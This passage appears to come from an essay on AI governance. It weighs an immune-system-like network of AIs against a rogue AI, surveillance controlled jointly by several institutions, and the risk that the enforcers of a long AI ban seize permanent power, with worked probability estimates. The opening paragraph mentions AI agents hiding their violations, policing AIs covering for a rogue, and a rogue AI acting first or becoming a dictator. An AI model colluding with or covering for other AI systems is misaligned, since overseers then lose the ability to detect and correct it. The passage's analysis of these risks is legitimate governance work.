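Turchin and colleagues compare a net of AIs to the body's immune system. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue AI, and nobody could take over the world by capturing one of them. But a rogue could act before the others responded, for instance by releasing a virus, and the net might break down into war or a dictatorship by one AI. The AIs policing the net might also cover for the rogue, much as OpenAI's agents tried to hide their violations during the attack on Hugging Face. Using models from different developers would reduce this danger, though models with similar training may fail in similar ways.

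Several human institutions could also share control of a surveillance system. In an arrangement that Bostrom calls "structured transparency", independent parties all have to give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they need. Suppose five bodies must all approve a request, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. Only one abusive request in 100,000 would succeed. But if each body also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, 41 per cent of legitimate requests would fail.

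Letting any three of the five bodies approve a request would bring both error rates below 1 per cent. This works only if the bodies judge independently, and a government could end that independence by appointing the heads of all five.

### When the enforcers are the catastrophe

Critics of permanent delay fear that a ban would be an existential catastrophe because of stagnation, but a world tyranny could also be one, even if humanity did not need superintelligence. Bostrom worries that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a world government's constitution could last extremely long, because the government would face no rival states and could use AI to entrench itself. *Against the Empire* (2008) considers global totalitarianism the most lasting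 of the social dangers to an advanced civilisation.

A regime that obeyed its own ban would lack the most powerful AI tools for staying in control. But its leaders would command the inspectors and know where the chips were, so they could secretly exempt themselves. Whoever captured the regime could then start the intelligence explosion with nobody left to stop them.

The danger grows with the length of the delay. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody captures the enforcement system and sets up a permanent tyranny. The total chance would then be about 3 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over a thousand. If such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, the yearly risk in Binder's example doubles to 0.2 per cent. The best delay then falls from 29 years to 23, and the chance of success falls from 96 per cent to 94. With a 1 per cent chance of capture each year, the best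 delay is only seven years, and the chance of success is 84 per cent, not much better than the 80 per cent from launching at once.

A decades-long ban could still do lasting harm. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, where people are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. Distrust from years of surveillance might similarly outlast an AI pause. But East Germany's government fell after about 40 years, partly because its citizens could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many tried to leave. People under a world regime would have no other country to compare theirs with or move to.

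If a ban never ends, any fixed yearly chance of permanent capture makes catastrophe certain in the long run, just as constant background risk does. Its supporters would need safeguards against tyranny that kept improving for as long as the ban lasted. That would be difficult, because as training got cheaper, the authorities would have to watch people more closely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open research questions how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. Governments could begin enforcing a 30-year ban at chip factories and data centres without full answers, but they would need them before inspecting people's homes.
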